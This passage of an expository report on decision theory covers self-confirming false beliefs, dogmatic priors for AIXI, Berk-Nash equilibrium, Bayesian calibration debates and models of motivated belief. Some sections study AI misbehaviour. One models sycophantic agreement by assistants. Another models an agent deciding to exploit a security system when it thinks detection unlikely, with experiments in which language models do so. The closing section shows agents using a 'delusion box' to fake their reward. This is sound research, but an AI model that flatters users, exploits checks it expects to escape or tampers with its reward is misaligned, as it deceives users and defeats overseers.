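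Here, treating the choice as an intervention gives the wrong prediction. An agent that defects and still thinks its copy is as likely as not to cooperate is mistaken, because the copy will defect too. The same program causes both choices, whereas nothing linked the imitator's choice of box to the prize. Defenders of causal decision theory, which evaluates actions as interventions, can reply that predicting and choosing are different tasks. The agent could use interventions to compare its options, then condition on its choice to predict what its copy will do. To make that prediction, it would need to know what its choice has in common with its copy's. The imitator went wrong because it lacked that kind of knowledge about itself.

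## False beliefs that updating never corrects

An agent can have an accurate self-model, treat its own actions correctly and still keep a false belief forever. The agent gets evidence only about the actions it tries, so a false belief can last if it leads the agent to avoid the one action that would refute it.

### Two buttons

Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons at each step. Button A pays 0.5 every time. The agent has never pressed button B. It gives a probability of 0.9 to the hypothesis that B ends all reward for good, and 0.1 to the hypothesis that B pays 1 a step for ever. Its discount factor is 0.9, so each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by a tenth. A reward of 1 at every step is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10, and the two buttons compare as follows:

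Always pressing A: 0.5 × 10 = 5

Pressing B: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1

The agent presses A and receives 0.5, as it would under either hypothesis about B. Its credence therefore stays at 0.9, and it repeats the same calculation at the next step. If B really pays 1, the agent loses half the possible reward and never finds out. More patience wouldn't help, because A is worth five times as much as B at every discount factor.

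The result depends on the fear that B does permanent damage. Suppose the agent thinks instead that B probably pays nothing, but that it could go back to A afterwards. Trying B once is then worth

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (0 + 0.9 × 5) = 5.05

This is slightly more than 5, so the agent tries B and learns the truth. With a discount factor of 0.8, the values are 2.3 for trying B and 2.5 for staying with A, so this less patient agent never tries B. An impatient agent can therefore keep a false belief about a harmless button, and an agent that fears an irreversible loss can keep one no matter how patient it is.

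The agent isn't reasoning badly. If it had good grounds for the 0.9, pressing A would be the right choice, and it could not learn whether those grounds are good from anything it observes while pressing A. It also satisfies conservation of expected evidence, since it expects its credence about B to stay the same, and the credence does.

### Dogmatic priors

A richer set of hypotheses doesn't remove the problem. AIXI, the ideal agent that considers every environment a computer program could generate, has about the richest set anyone has proposed. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a suitable prior can nevertheless make it follow almost any fixed routine. The construction has four steps:

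1. Take any prior AIXI could use, and let ξ be the average of all its environments, weighted by that prior.
2. Choose any policy π that a computer could carry out, such as always pressing A.
3. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 for ever once the agent departs from it. Leike and Hutter call this "hell".
4. Combine the two into a new mixture, ξ′ = ½ν + ½εξ, where ε is a small positive number.

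The weights here add up to less than 1, which AIXI's framework allows. Every environment keeps some positive weight, so the new prior rules none of them out. After rescaling, ν has a weight of 1 / (1 + ε) and ξ has a weight of ε / (1 + ε). While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it could observe, so these weights never change.

Suppose the best possible stream of rewards has a value of 1. Departing from π is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most ε / (1 + ε), which is less than ε. AIXI therefore follows π as long as ξ gives π an expected value above ε. If ε is 0.01, the odds on hell are 100 to 1, and AIXI follows π as long as it expects more than 1 percent of the maximum reward. Leike and Hutter call this prior dogmatic because the fear of hell makes the agent conform to an arbitrary ideology.

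The method works even if the average ξ is not one of the agent's hypotheses. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives each environment a twin that behaves the same way while the agent follows π and punishes any departure from π. The prior gives each twin far more weight than the original.

Dogmatic priors are hard to exclude by a general rule, even if nobody would choose one. AIXI's prior depends on the programming language used to measure the length of programs, and Leike and Hutter consider the languages behind dogmatic priors unnatural. One proposal is to accept only languages that can run programs from a standard language with a short translator, and vice versa. For a dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, a translator from the standard language needs at most 7 bits. In the other direction, the translator's length depends on how complicated the policy is, so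 a simple dogma needs only a slightly longer translator. The proposal also leaves open which language should be the standard.

The choice of language matters little for an agent that only predicts, because changing it adds at most a fixed number of errors. An agent that acts has no such guarantee. In an example from Leike and Hutter, an agent earns a point for each binary digit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third digit right, which is worse than guessing at random.

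These results undermine several claims that AIXI is optimal. Shane Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test uses AIXI's own prior. But an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a test that uses a different prior, and for some choices of the test's prior, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal. For any policy and any rival, there is an environment that rewards the policy's action at the first point where the two differ and punishes the rival's action.

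While AIXI follows its own policy, its estimate of the reward it will get from that policy is guaranteed to converge to the truth. But it can still be wrong about everything it avoids. Leike and Hutter describe an exception to this problem. If the agent can fully observe its situation, can always recover from its mistakes, and looks further and further ahead, its performance approaches the best possible.

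### When every hypothesis is wrong

Economists study the same kind of trap in games with several players. In a self-confirming equilibrium, which Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced in 1993, each player does what is best given her beliefs, and her beliefs agree with everything she observes. Those beliefs can still be false about what would happen if she acted differently. The agent that always presses A is a one-player example.

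The truth about B is among that agent's hypotheses, and one press would reveal it. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) extended the idea to agents whose hypotheses may all be false. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each player does what is best given her belief, and her belief best fits the data that her own behaviour produces. Self-confirming equilibrium is a special case in which the player's set of hypotheses includes the truth.

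To measure fit, let Q(y | a) be the true probability of outcome y after action a, let Qθ(y | a) be its probability under hypothesis θ, and let π(a) be how often the agent takes action a. The misfit of θ is

Σₐ π(a) × Σᵧ Q(y | a) × ln(Q(y | a) / Qθ(y | a))

The inner sum, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero if the hypothesis gives the true probabilities and grows as the hypothesis makes the actual outcomes more surprising. As data accumulate, Bayes' rule moves credence towards the hypotheses with the least misfit, even if none of them fits well. An action that the agent never takes has weight π(a) = 0, so it adds nothing to the outer sum, however wrong a hypothesis is about it.

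*Epistemic Traps* uses this theory to model sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to agree with users who are wrong. An assistant can agree with the user's mistake or correct it, and the user then approves or disapproves. The assistant assumes that if agreeing wins approval with probability θ, correcting wins it with probability 1 − θ. This assumption rules out a user who likes both answers.

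Suppose the user approves of 60 percent of agreements and 80 percent of corrections. An assistant that always agrees will settle on θ = 0.6. That value fits its data perfectly but implies that corrections would win approval only 40 percent of the time, so the assistant keeps agreeing. An assistant that always corrects will settle on θ = 0.2 and keep correcting. Both are Berk-Nash equilibria, though always correcting wins a third more approval.

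Here, occasional experiments don't help. If the assistant agrees in a share s of cases, the best-fitting value is

θ = s × 0.6 + (1 − s) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.2 + 0.4s

This is above 0.5 whenever s is above 0.75. An assistant that makes corrections in 10 percent of cases therefore settles on θ = 0.56 and still prefers to agree, despite regular evidence that corrections do better. In its model, only a lower θ can account for the approval of its corrections, but the much larger number of approved agreements keeps θ high.

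If agreeing and correcting both usually fail, the assistant has no stable choice between them. Suppose users approve of 20 percent of agreements and 40 percent of corrections. If the assistant always agrees, it learns θ = 0.2, which favours correcting. If it always corrects, it learns θ = 0.6, which favours agreeing. With this model, correcting is the only lasting behaviour if corrections succeed more than half the time and agreements less than half. An assistant that had learned the two rates separately would correct the user whenever corrections did better.

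### The threshold for deception

The same paper has a second model, in which an agent can exploit a security system or report honestly. An undetected exploit pays 100, a detected one costs 100, and an honest report pays 10. If the agent thinks it will be caught with probability p, it expects an exploit to pay

100 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 100 − 200p

This is more than 10 if p is below 0.45. The agent can consider only values of p within a fixed range. The main theorem covers the case where the true risk is above 0.45, which makes honesty the better choice.

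| Agent | Values of p it can consider | Lasting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | All below 0.45 | Always exploits |
| Conflicted | Some below 0.45 and some above | Honesty is an equilibrium, but some available beliefs would justify an exploit |
| Pessimistic | All above 0.45 | Always honest |

Suppose the true risk of being caught is 0.8, but an overconfident agent can consider only values up to 0.1. However often it is caught, its estimate settles on 0.1, the closest value available. It keeps expecting to gain 80 from each exploit but loses 60 on average. Constant testing doesn't correct this false belief because the agent cannot consider any risk above 0.1.

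In the paper, exploiting the system counts as rationalizable for a conflicted agent with a range from 0.1 to 0.6, because an honest agent gets no evidence against a low estimate of the risk. But a Bayesian agent that remembers everything could not exploit the system indefinitely, because continued exploiting would move it towards 0.6 until it stopped.

The pessimistic agent is honest for the same reason that the agent in the first example never presses B, and it would remain honest even if the true risk were zero. The researchers recommend building such pessimism into AI systems, for example by preventing a risk-assessing component from ever reporting a low probability of failure. This trades accuracy for safety, because the agent will be wrong whenever the risk is low. The method also protects only against actions whose risk estimates the designer thought to constrain.

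The researchers tested both models on six language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2. They did not train these language models during the experiments. The language models learned only from the record of their last ten rounds in the prompt. Each run lasted 50 rounds, and the researchers repeated every condition ten times.

In the sycophancy experiment, language models chose between agreeing with a false claim, such as that the earth is flat, and correcting it. The researchers varied the probability of reward for each answer over a ten-by-ten grid. When corrections usually earned a reward and agreement usually did not, the median rate of agreement at the end of a run was close to zero. When both usually earned a reward, results varied much more between runs. When neither did, the models switched answers most often. These results match the theory, but a far simpler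 habit could also explain much of the pattern. A model that repeats an answer after a reward and switches after a failure would also settle on one answer when rewards are common and keep switching when they are rare, without believing that one answer's success implies the other's failure.

The deception experiment is weaker evidence because the researchers created the models' beliefs with instructions. They told the overconfident models that they estimated the risk of detection at under 10 percent and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". These models exploited the system almost every time, even as the risk approached certainty, while models in the pessimistic condition almost never did, even at zero risk. This shows that the models followed their instructions, not that training produces agents with such narrow ranges of belief. The conflicted models exploited the system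 at intermediate rates and often continued above the threshold of 0.45, perhaps because their memory was short. After ten honest rounds, a model had no record of ever being caught.

### Certain of being right in the long run

In 1982 the statistician Dawid proved, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, that a coherent agent is certain in advance that its forecasts will be well calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30 percent of the days to which she gives a 30 percent chance of rain. A coherent agent in one of these traps therefore does not expect the poor record that might alert it to its false belief.

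The proof builds on conservation of expected evidence. If rain counts as 1 and dry weather as 0, the forecaster's expected difference between each day's outcome and her forecast is zero, whatever has happened before. The differences are then like her winnings in a long series of fair bets with limited stakes, which average out to zero in the limit with probability 1. The same is true for the days on which her forecast was about 30 percent, provided that there are infinitely many of them.

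Because of the fan beside its barometer, the greenhouse controller reaches a credence of 0.8 in rain on 80 days out of 100. It expects 64 of those 80 days to be wet, but only about 40 are. Its own model gives a count that low a probability of about two in a billion. But it has no hypothesis about the fan, so if it treats the two rates for its barometer as known, this record doesn't change how it interprets the next fall in pressure. It remains certain that its forecasts will be calibrated in the long run.

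Dawid thought that the theorem had "destructive implications for the theory of coherence". A sensible forecaster would want to allow for the possibility that her forecasts are systematically off, but a coherent one gives it probability zero. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that no prior can justify this confidence by producing calibrated forecasts whatever happens. For example, if the weather is wet exactly when the forecast probability of rain is below 0.5, every forecast is wrong by at least 0.5, as with the complacent heating rule.

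The theorem requires the forecaster to learn each outcome before making the next forecast. Suppose she gives every toss of a coin a 0.5 probability of landing heads because she doesn't know how it is biased, and nobody tells her the results. She can't be confident that about half the tosses will land heads, since the coin could be biased either way. An agent can therefore doubt its calibration about things it never observes. This includes button B, but the agent's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 already include that doubt, and it doesn't make B worth pressing.

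### Is this certainty arrogant?

In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) argues that this kind of certainty counts against Bayesianism as a theory of rationality. In his main example, an agent sees an endless series of ones and zeros, one digit at a time. After each digit, it states its credence that the series has some property, such as ending in a single digit repeated forever. It succeeds if its credence eventually stays on the correct side of one half.

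Every Bayesian agent is certain that its credence will converge to the truth, but Belot shows that each fails on infinitely many series. An agent is open-minded if, whatever it has seen so far, some continuation would raise its credence to one half or more and another would lower it below one half. Suppose an agent gives a credence of 0.5 to the digits being tosses of a fair coin and 0.5 to their eventually settling, including 0.05 to a series of nothing but ones. Each digit halves the weight of the coin hypothesis, so after four ones that weight is about 0.03, less than the 0.05 still on the all-ones series. The agent now thinks the series will probably settle. Someone choosing digits to fool an open-minded agent can raise its credence like this, then lower it, and repeat this forever, so that the agent never makes up its mind.

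Belot also argues that such failures are typical, in a sense defined by a game. Two players take turns adding a block of digits to a series. A set of series is negligible if the second player can always keep the finished series out of it. The set of series on which an open-minded agent succeeds is negligible, because on each turn the second player can add a block that raises the agent's credence above one half and then lowers it again. So the agent gives probability zero to failure, even though it fails on all but a negligible set of series.

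An agent's confidence also doesn't depend on how hard its problem is. A coin's bias is easy to learn, and any agent that spreads its credence over all possible biases will almost certainly find the right one. With infinitely many possible outcomes instead of two, learning can fail. Belot cites a theorem by David Freedman that for any two hypotheses about the chances, an agent can have a prior that leads it to take the first seriously but come to believe the second when the first is true. Such an agent observes everything and has the truth among its hypotheses, but it becomes ever more confident of a falsehood, having been certain at the start that this would not happen.

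Belot considers two replies. The first is to dismiss the series on which an agent fails as far-fetched sceptical scenarios, like the idea that life is a dream. But evidence eventually rules out every false hypothesis about the series, so they aren't sceptical scenarios in the usual sense. The second is to forbid open-minded priors. Belot finds this implausible because a chaotic system can behave regularly for long periods, and one can reasonably think that no finite record would settle whether the regularity will last. Agents that aren't open-minded also face the calibration problem, since every Bayesian forecaster is miscalibrated on typical series.

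In *Bayesian humility*, Elga (2015) replies that the certainty comes from an optional axiom called countable additivity, under which the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose an agent that rejects this axiom gives 0.5 to a pump's running for ever and 0.5 to its breaking down some day, but 0 to its breaking down on any particular day. After a thousand days without a breakdown, its credence that the pump will run for ever is still 0.5. It can predict this in advance, so it gives a probability of at least 0.5 to never learning the truth. This agent is humble, but it learns nothing from a thousand days of evidence. With countable additivity, the probabilities for the separate days would have to add up to 0.5, and days without a breakdown would raise the agent's credence that the pump will run for ever.

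Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, reject Belot's measure of what is typical. In the game with blocks of digits, the second player can add a huge run of ones and then an even longer run of zeros on each turn, so the proportion of ones in a typical series swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 for ever. An agent whose prior gave probability 1 to what is typical in this sense would have to be certain that proportions never settle down, and such certainty is not modest. Cisewski and colleagues propose that modesty should mean responding to new facts in a way that helps resolve disagreements.

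Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, answer that this attacks conditions Belot never endorsed. Belot objects that Bayesianism forbids an agent to think it might fail, and one can make that objection without requiring the agent to expect typical series. This seems the fairer reading, and it makes Elga's reply more relevant, since Elga shows which axiom to give up to permit that doubt. But neither side considers how long an agent's errors will last, which is the more urgent question for an agent built to work for years rather than forever.

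### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to make the agent explore. Suppose it presses B with a probability of 0.01 at each step, whatever it believes, and then does what is best given the result. If B gives a reward of 1, the agent's expected reward rises from 5 to about 5.46. If B is a trap, its expected reward falls to about 4.54, and it is certain to press B eventually and lose all later reward. The agent itself estimates that exploring lowers its expected reward from 5 to about 4.63, so it would turn exploration off if it could.

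Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds periods of exploration to an agent like AIXI. With any prior, the gap between its expected reward and the best available from its current position shrinks to zero on average over time. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard, because an agent can meet it by falling into a trap, where nothing better is available. BayesExp must also take actions that it believes are very likely to be disastrous. Exploration is much safer when a designer can limit the damage, for instance by heating only one tray of seedlings.

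Another remedy is to test the model as a whole against the data. The designers calculate how probable the agent's record would be if one of its hypotheses were true, and look for new hypotheses if the probability is too low. This test would immediately expose the fan's model, where that probability is two in a billion. It would also expose the overconfident exploiter's model if that agent were caught eight times in ten attempts, because even under its most pessimistic hypothesis, the probability of a result that bad is less than one in two million.

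Such a test departs from Bayes' rule, because it can lead the agent to abandon all its hypotheses without having a better one. Someone has to choose the threshold, and a test that runs every day will eventually give a false alarm. It also can't detect errors about actions the agent never takes, so the agent that always presses A would pass, as would the assistant that always agrees. But if the assistant made corrections in 10 percent of cases, its model would predict approval for about 9 of 20 corrections, and about 16 would be approved. Under the model, a result that high has a probability of about 1 in 900. The assistant needs the test as well as this exploration, because exploration alone leaves it agreeing.

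An agent can also keep a set of priors and update each one separately. Suppose the set contains every prior that assigns a probability between 0.1 and 0.6 to B giving a reward of 1 forever. Pressing B is worth between 1 and 6 under these priors. An agent that relies on its most pessimistic prior will still press A, while one that relies on its most optimistic prior will press B. The optimistic agent is harder to trap in a dogma but more likely to press a button that ends all reward.

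In 2015 the philosopher Brian Weatherson argued that Belot's objection is a good one against agents with a single prior but does not easily extend to agents with a set of priors. Suppose one prior in the set treats the digits as fair coin tosses, and another gives all its credence to series that eventually settle. Each gives probability 1 to the other being wrong forever, so an agent with both need not be certain that its opinions will converge on the truth. This requires priors that disagree about what has probability zero. If a finite set of priors agrees on that, each gives probability 1 to all the others converging on the truth too. But the disagreement also prevents the agent from learning whether the series will settle. After a million ones in a row, the first prior still gives settling a probability of 0, and the second still gives it 1.

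## When holding a belief pays

The agent that never presses button B would gain by learning the truth about it. Some other false beliefs benefit the people who hold them. Someone waiting for exam results has a better week if she is confident of passing, whatever the results are. If feeling better counts towards an agent's payoff, the agent has a motive to believe something whether or not it is true. Bayes' rule has no term for that motive, so models of motivated belief have to include it elsewhere.

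### Statements as evidence about oneself

In 1984 the psychologists George Quattrone and Amos Tversky asked people to keep a hand in cold water for as long as they could stand it. They then told some people that an inborn heart condition that shortens life increases tolerance to cold after exercise, and told others that it reduces it. After a minute on an exercise bike, most people's tolerance changed in the direction that indicated a healthy heart. Changing how long they kept a hand in the water could not improve their hearts, so all they could gain was good news.

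*Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) takes this experiment as its model of self-deception. It distinguishes three levels of belief. A deep belief drives what a person does, but she cannot observe it directly. A stated belief is an action that she chooses, like any other, for its results. An experienced belief is what she infers about her deep belief from her own statement, and it determines how she feels. In this report's terms, the deep belief is her acting credence and the experienced belief is her self-ascribed credence.

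Let θ be the hidden trait, such as her cold tolerance or a deep belief, and let x be an action. Her total payoff is

V(x, θ) = u(x, θ) + λ × Σₜ v(t) × p(t | x)

The first term is the ordinary payoff of x, given the true θ. The sum covers every value t that the trait could have. In it, p(t | x) is the probability she gives to t after seeing herself do x, v(t) is how good it would feel to discover that the trait is t, and λ is the weight she gives to such news. If λ is above zero, she will sometimes choose an action with a lower ordinary payoff because it reflects well on her. When the trait is a deep belief about the world, v(t) becomes the payoff she would expect from x if her deep belief were t.

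Mijović-Prelec and Prelec tested the model on 85 Princeton students who were unfamiliar with Korean characters. The students first sorted 100 characters into "male-like" and "female-like", and earned 2 cents whenever they agreed with the majority of an earlier group. They then saw the same characters in a different order. They guessed each character's type before it appeared, and classified it again afterwards. Each correct guess and each correct classification earned 2 cents, but the students learned no results until the end. A student who has guessed "male" and then sees a rather female character can admit that she guessed wrong or decide that it looks male after all. The second choice cannot make her guess correct, and will probably cost her 2 cents.

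Let a be the reward for a correct guess and c the reward for a correct classification, and let θ be her deep credence that the character is male. After a guess of "male", her two possible answers are worth

V(male) = (a + c) × θ + λ × (a + c) × m

V(female) = a × θ + c × (1 − θ) + λ × (a × f + c × (1 − f))

where m and f are the credences in "male" that she would infer from giving each answer. If λ is zero, she answers "male" only when θ is above 0.5.

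Suppose a, c and λ are all 1, and every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If she takes her answers at face value, she assumes she says "male" only when θ is above 0.5, so she infers a credence of 0.75 from "male" and 0.25 from "female". Then V(male) is 2θ + 1.5 and V(female) is 2, so she says "male" whenever θ is above 0.25. When θ is between 0.25 and 0.5, her statement contradicts her deep belief, but she believes the statement anyway.

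If she knows about her motive, she discounts her own answers. In the only consistent solution, she says "male" whenever θ is above one third, and infers a credence of two thirds from "male" and one sixth from "female". Knowing her motive makes her more honest, but she still says "male" for some characters she thinks are probably female.

Both students condition on what they say, but the one who takes her answers at face value uses the wrong probability of saying "male" for a given θ, because her self-model leaves out her motive. The imitator in the prize and frog example made a similar mistake when it explained its choice of box by knowledge that only the expert had. This student's average inferred credence is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625, although her deep credences average 0.5. The student who knows her motive correctly accounts for the bias in her statements, so her average is 2/3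 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/6 = 0.5, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

With a strong enough motive, she will say "male" even if she is certain deep down that the character is female. If she always says "male", the answer reveals nothing, and her inferred credence stays at 0.5. But if she ever said "female", she would take it as proof that her guess was wrong. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec calculate that she will always say "male" when λ is above 2c/a, but for simplicity they assume that both answers are equally convincing, which is not true here. Without that assumption, the threshold is 2c/(a − c), and a must be larger than c.

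They tell the story of a doctoral student who had nothing to show for about six years of work and announced that she would finish her dissertation within the year. When a friend laughed and told her she would never finish, she threw her sherry in his face. She may have convinced herself that she would finish, or she may have known that she probably wouldn't, and said she would because people would have believed the opposite all too easily.

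### What the students did

The researchers also offered a $40 bonus to each of the three students in one group who classified most accurately, and to each of the three in another group who guessed most accurately. Students in the second group had more reason to want their guesses to look right, although nothing they did after guessing could improve their chances of winning.

| Share of trials, in percent | Bonus for classifications | Bonus for guesses |
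|---|---|---|
| Guess and both classifications agree | 42.2 | 43.8 |
| Student changes her classification to match her guess | 18.3 | 23.4 |
| Student changes her classification although it matched her guess | 11.7 | 8.6 |
| Student keeps her classification and admits a wrong guess | 27.8 | 24.3 |

The third row shows how often students changed their minds for no apparent reason. In the group with the bonus for guesses, students reversed their earlier classification in 49 percent of the trials where the guess contradicted it and in 16 percent of those where the guess agreed with it. In the other group, the figures were 40 and 22 percent. At the individual level, guesses significantly influenced 73 percent of students with the bonus for guesses and 53 percent of the others. Part of this difference may simply be because a bonus for classifying accurately gives students a reason to look harder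 at the characters.

The 30 most biased students confirmed 76 percent of their guesses. They were the most accurate group at first, but their accuracy fell from 66.2 to 62.8 percent, and confirming a guess did not make them more confident. Confidence rose most in students who confirmed about 65 percent of their guesses. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec infer that the most biased students no longer believed their answers, because nobody can expect to guess three out of four random events correctly. Their inference fits the model, but the experiment did not measure what the students knew about their own bias.

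Clear feedback makes this kind of self-deception harder. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, told people that speed at a dot-tracking task was a sign of high or low intelligence. People shifted their speed in the flattering direction only if the feedback on their performance was vague. Precise figures presumably make it harder to mistake a deliberate change of speed for a natural one, and so to treat an intervention as an observation. *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception* reports that people who had cheated on a first test using an answer key overestimated their scores on the next two tests, which had no key. Only on the fourth test did they no longer overestimate significantly. The Princeton students never got feedback that could have corrected them.

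### A prior chosen for its comfort

In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) model an agent that enjoys both good outcomes and expecting them. Before any evidence arrives, the model gives the agent the beliefs that maximise its average well-being over its whole life, calculated with the true probabilities. The agent takes these beliefs as given, makes the best decisions it can with them, and updates them by Bayes' rule.

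Suppose an investor with a wealth of 1 can bet any share of it at even odds on an event with a true probability of 0.6. Her utility is the natural logarithm of her final wealth. If her credence is p, her best stake is 2p − 1 of her wealth. A credence of about 0.82 maximises her average well-being, and the table compares this credence with the true probability.

| Her credence | Share of wealth staked | Utility she expects | Average utility she gets | Mean of the two |
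|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20% | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.82 | 64% | 0.222 | −0.112 | 0.055 |

The optimist bets too much and does worse than if she had not bet at all, but her pleasure in anticipating the result more than makes up for it. Slight optimism does especially little harm. Raising her credence from 0.60 to 0.61 adds 0.004 to the utility she expects and takes only 0.0002 from what she gets, because a stake close to the best one does almost as well.

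The same motive can also produce pessimists. In one of Brunnermeier and Parker's examples, investors can bet for or against an asset that does well with probability 0.75. In equilibrium, 78 percent of them believe this probability is 0.82 and buy the asset, while 22 percent believe it is 0.38 and bet against it.

These agents never break Bayes' rule, which doesn't restrict where a prior comes from. The fault is that their priors depend on what would be pleasant to believe. Because the model sets an agent's credences for every possible history in advance, it can also make those credences insensitive to experience. For instance, if the investor treats each bet as unrelated to earlier ones, her belief is self-endorsed and a run of losses does not change it.

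The process that selects the prior has to use the true probability of 0.6, but the investor must not know how the process works, or she could work back from 0.82 to 0.6. Brunnermeier and Parker think this selection is unconscious and hard-wired in people. They also suggest that people restrain their optimism by thinking harder when the stakes are high.

### Forgetting bad news

*Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2002) lets the agent interfere with her memory rather than her prior. She wants to be confident because confidence motivates her to work. Suppose a project takes effort worth 25 euros and earns 100 euros if it succeeds. When she plans in advance, she wants to do the work if her credence in success is above 0.25. But when the time comes, she gives future benefits half weight relative to immediate effort, so she will do the work only if her credence is above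 0.5.

Her credence is 0.8 if she has had no bad news about her abilities and 0.4 if she has. After bad news she would still like her later self to do the work, but at 0.4 her later self will refuse. She might therefore try to forget the news, for example by avoiding reminders or finding reasons to dismiss it. Her later self knows that she does this. If bad news stays away with probability q, and she remembers it with probability r when it comes, then

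P(no bad news | none remembered) = q / (q + (1 − q) × (1 − r))

Suppose q is 0.5 and she always forgets bad news. When she remembers none, the probability that there was none is 0.5, so her credence in success is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, which is high enough for her to work. But if bad news comes 80 percent of the time, her credence is only 0.48. She then does no work even when there has been no bad news, because she would remember none either way.

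She follows Bayes' rule and departs from ideal reasoning only by losing evidence. Forgetting does not raise her average credence, since 0.6 is also the credence she would have expected to have before any news. It helps her because 0.6 is above the level at which she starts to work and 0.4 is below it. If she took her memory at face value, her credence would be 0.8 whenever she remembered no bad news, and her average credence would also rise.

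In the full model, where the disutility of effort varies, one person can have several stable habits. If she trusts her memory, forgetting bad news could make her so overconfident that she is better off remembering it. If she distrusts it, forgetting raises her confidence only moderately and may be worthwhile. Selective memory can also have the same lasting effects as a misspecified model. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2024) find this close connection in *Selective memory equilibrium*, which studies where behaviour settles if an agent recalls some events more easily than others.

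### Deciding what to believe

The motive can also come in after the update. According to Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, a person's mind first works out the probability of each hypothesis by Bayes' rule, without her being aware of it. It then selects the hypothesis that is most valuable to accept, and this becomes her conscious belief. Suppose the probability that the climate is changing dramatically comes out at 0.2. If accepting this is worth 10 when it is true and 2 when it is false, its expected value is

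0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6

If rejecting climate change has an expected value of 2, she will believe in it, with a confidence of 3.6 − 2 = 1.6. Bayes' rule governs her inference but not her selection of a belief. Her confidence is a difference between two values, so it isn't a probability and need not be coherent. Rigoli compares this to Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God because of what the believer stands to gain. Pascal offered this as advice, while Rigoli suggests that people already form beliefs this way without noticing.

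In this model, a person's belief is influenced by how much she would lose by wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, but not by merely wanting it to be true. If its truth would please her by 5 units whichever hypothesis she accepts, the expected values of accepting and rejecting it rise by the same amount, so her choice stays the same. Rigoli finds better evidence that these losses affect belief than that people have a general bias towards optimism. In a 2009 experiment by Harris and colleagues, people estimated the chance that a child would pick a poisonous apple in an orchard. Their estimates were higher if the child's father could put up a fence after hearing them than if he could do nothing.

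These people may have raised their estimates without changing their beliefs, because a high number might get the fence built. Their estimates were actions with consequences, like the stated beliefs in the self-signalling model. A similar doubt applies to the selection stage in general, because caution can look like a biased belief. At a credence of 0.2 in rain, the greenhouse controller closes its roof whenever that costs less than 20 euros, even though it thinks rain unlikely. To show that people deceive themselves in the way Rigoli describes, an experiment would have to find the biased belief in choices where they gain nothing from caution.

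Rigoli links the model to the biologist Robert Trivers's theory that people evolved to deceive themselves because those who believe their own lies are harder to catch. *Protesting too much* suggests instead that people deceive themselves to see themselves as moral, and that deceiving others with a clear conscience is a side benefit.

### Believing that one has deceived oneself

An attempt at self-deception can also fail without the person noticing. In *No, Really, I've Deceived Myself* (Read the Sequences), Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a conversation with a woman who had thought of herself as an atheist at school. She decided to act as if she believed in God, and told him that over time she had really come to believe. But she kept saying "I believe in God", never "There is a God". When he asked why she was religious, she talked about the benefits of believing in God, never about anything God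 had done for her. She also agreed that someone who only wanted the truth would never even consider God as a hypothesis.

Yudkowsky concludes that the woman has not deceived herself about God but honestly believes that she has. Her acting credence in God is low and her self-ascribed credence is high, as with the man who says he has a dragon in his garage. She is also wrong about her own history, because she thinks her plan to deceive herself worked. If she expects belief in God to comfort her and thinks that she believes, she may still get the comfort she wanted, much as a placebo can help a patient who expects it to.

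This diagnosis rests on a few hours of talk. By Ramsey's test, what she does matters more than how she phrases it, and she still celebrates Purim although she knows the archaeological evidence against the story behind it. But her observance doesn't settle the question, because she would have the same reason to observe if she valued only the effects of believing. A better test would be a choice that depended on whether God exists and not on her image of herself as a believer.

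In *Don’t Believe You’ll Self-Deceive* (Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky advises people to keep telling themselves that any attempt at self-deception will fail. The thought will then come to mind whenever they are tempted, making the attempt more likely to fail. In the self-signalling model, this amounts to discounting one's own statements instead of taking them at face value. Discounting would protect a person from being deceived by her own statements, but it might not stop her from making them, because a strong enough motive produces the same statements even when she gives them no credit.

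### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, ask what an artificial agent would do if it could change its own observations. Their agents closely resemble AIXI and can use a "delusion box", a device that can replace input from the outside world with any input the agent chooses. Ring and Orseau compare four kinds of agent, which differ in what they maximise.

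| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward signal it receives | Yes, to give itself the highest reward |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal defined by its observations | Yes, to produce the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations easy to predict |
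| Knowledge-seeking | Information about its environment | No, because the box cuts off that information |

Success for the first three depends only on their inputs. LessWrong's *Delusion box* points out that a reinforcement-learning agent would replace its input with one that signals maximum reward, whatever the effect on the outside world.

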